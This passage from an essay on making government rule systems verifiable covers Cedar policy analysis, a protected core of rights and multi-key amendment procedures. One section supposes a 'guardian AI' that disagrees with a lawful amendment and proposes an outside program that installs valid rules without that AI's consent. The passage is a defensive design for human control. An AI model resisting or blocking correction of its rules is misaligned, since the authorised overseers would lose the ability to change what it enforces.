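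A loss of secrecy would be harder to repair, because nobody can recall commitments to medical files once the office has published them. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system of records whose contents would stay private even from someone with unlimited computing power. No ordinary commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, so a designer who chooses permanent privacy must rely on an assumption for binding.

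### When the meaning of a right changes

Even with perfect cryptography, the office would prove only that it followed the rule it committed to on 1 January, and the law may have changed since. In *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978), a court on the Isle of Man had sentenced a 15-year-old boy to three strokes of the birch, and the island's government argued that the punishment did not outrage local opinion. The European Court of Human Rights held that the punishment was degrading and therefore forbidden. It called the European Convention on Human Rights "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions.

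A specification written when states signed the Convention in 1950 might well have left birching off a list of punishments that Europeans considered degrading. Software built on it could have kept a valid proof while violating the Convention as later interpreted. A fixed specification becomes outdated as the law changes, but one that officials can edit freely offers little protection against them.

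A rule may also change without anyone calling it an amendment. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes research by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron showing how agencies can in effect make rules by updating a model, with no public comment. Kroll and colleagues note that some systems learn from every decision, so a description of their rule is out of date as soon as the office publishes it. If a learned model affects who loses money, its weights are part of the rule, and each update should go through the same procedure as a change to the text.

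### A protected core and ordinary rules

One compromise is to divide the specification into two levels. A small core states what no ordinary rule may ever permit, and officials can change the rules below it as long as they respect the core. With K for the core, R′ for the amended rules and q for any request to do something, a program checks every amendment for:

∀q: allows(R′, q) → ¬forbids(K, q)

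Existing tools can do this for rules about who may do what. In Cedar, a language developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), rules either permit or forbid an action. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit" (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). AWS already uses Cedar for runtime gates that check AI agents' tool calls.

To compare two sets of rules, Cedar's analysis tool translates both into logic and has a solver search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If the solver finds such a request, it returns it. If there is none, the sets are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues proved that the translation is sound and complete, so the analysis neither misses differences nor reports false ones. Their test questions took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the possible results: the new set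 is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each allows something the other refuses.

Suppose the welfare office's core forbids suspending anyone who has had less than 7 days' notice or who has an unread reply or an open review. The ordinary rule requires 14 days' notice and repeats the other two conditions. To check an amendment, the office compares the new rules with a set that permits everything except what the core forbids. The amendment passes if the new rules are equivalent to that set or less permissive.

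| Proposed amendment | Compared with the current rule | Checked against the core |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' notice | Less permissive | Passes |
| 10 days' notice | More permissive | Passes |
| 5 days' notice | More permissive | Fails: a notice sent 5 days ago |
| 21 days' notice, but unread emails no longer count as replies | Incomparable | Fails: a notice sent 21 days ago and an unread email |

Whether 10 days' notice is fair remains a political choice, and the tool only shows that the core allows it.

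A core made only of prohibitions has a serious gap, because it allows any amendment that makes the rules less permissive, including one that bars claimants with debts from requesting a review. AWS gives a harmless example of the same effect, in which a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing service into three simpler ones, including a ban on access to private files. The comparison shows that the new rules are less permissive, though they look equivalent, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

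The core therefore also needs a list of things that must always stay permitted, such as requesting a review or reading one's own file:

∀q: guaranteed(q) → allows(R′, q)

In Cedar, only the check before installation protects these, since any ordinary "forbid" would override a "permit" added to the core.

Another risk is that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is safe for a rule that permits something, but not for one that forbids it. If a programmer renames the field "unread reply" in the database, Cedar could start ignoring the core's ban without anyone noticing. Cedar has a validator that catches most such errors, so the office should run it on the core whenever the data format changes.

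The comparison also takes the facts in each request as given. If a programmer changes the software to mark every scanned letter as "read", the Cedar rules stay the same, so the tool reports that they are equivalent even though unread replies are no longer protected. The office's commitment has to include the code that fills in these facts, and people have to review changes to that code.

### Who may amend the rules

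A gate can enforce the amendment procedure as well. Suppose five bodies, including the parliament, the highest court and an ombudsman, each hold a signing key. With time counted in days, the rule might be:

□(install(R′) → (signatures(R′) ≥ 3 ∧ ONCE[30,∞) published(R′) ∧ passes(R′)))

The office can install new rules only if at least three of the five bodies have signed them, the text has been public for at least 30 days, and the rules pass both checks against the core. Software can enforce these conditions by blocking an installation, and attestation can show which version is running. The record system in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* is designed to prevent back-dating, so it should stop the office from faking the 30 days.

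A delay gives opponents time to object, but it also slows improvements. After a judgment like *Tyrer*, the unlawful practice would continue for another month. Some amendments could avoid the delay because the comparison tool reports results separately for each type of action. An amendment could take effect at once if the tool shows that it permits suspensions in fewer cases and leaves everything claimants may do unchanged.

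The procedure must also work when a guardian AI disagrees with the amendment. With valid(R′) for rules that have met all the conditions, a second formula covers this:

□(valid(R′) → ◇[0,1] installed(R′))

A small program outside the guardian's control can install the rules within a day, so the guardian's consent is unnecessary.

None of this shows that the people holding the keys are entitled to them. A government that controls parliament and replaces the judges and the ombudsman with its own supporters has three keys, so every amendment it makes will satisfy the formula. A signature made under threat still counts as valid. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* links citizens' acceptance of an agency's authority to reasons, participation and review. A log can show that the office received 4,000 public comments, but not that anybody considered them.

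The core limits what such a government can do through ordinary amendments, but the core itself sometimes has to change. A ruling that extends a right, as *Tyrer* did, can take effect through the ordinary rules, because a new prohibition on the state never permits anything the core forbids. But a later government could repeal that prohibition in the same way unless somebody also adds it to the core. Other rulings may require removing something from the core. For example, if the core forbids all searches of medical records without an official's approval, a court might later decide that a search can go ahead without approval when a child is in immediate danger.

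Changing the core could require all five signatures and a year's delay. This would make capture harder but would also let one captured body block a correction that the other four support. Giving a key to a foreign or international court would make it harder for a government to control all the keyholders. In *Tyrer*, a court outside the island ruled against what the island's government said local people wanted. Some citizens would see such a keyholder as their best protection, and others as a body they never elected that can veto changes to their law.
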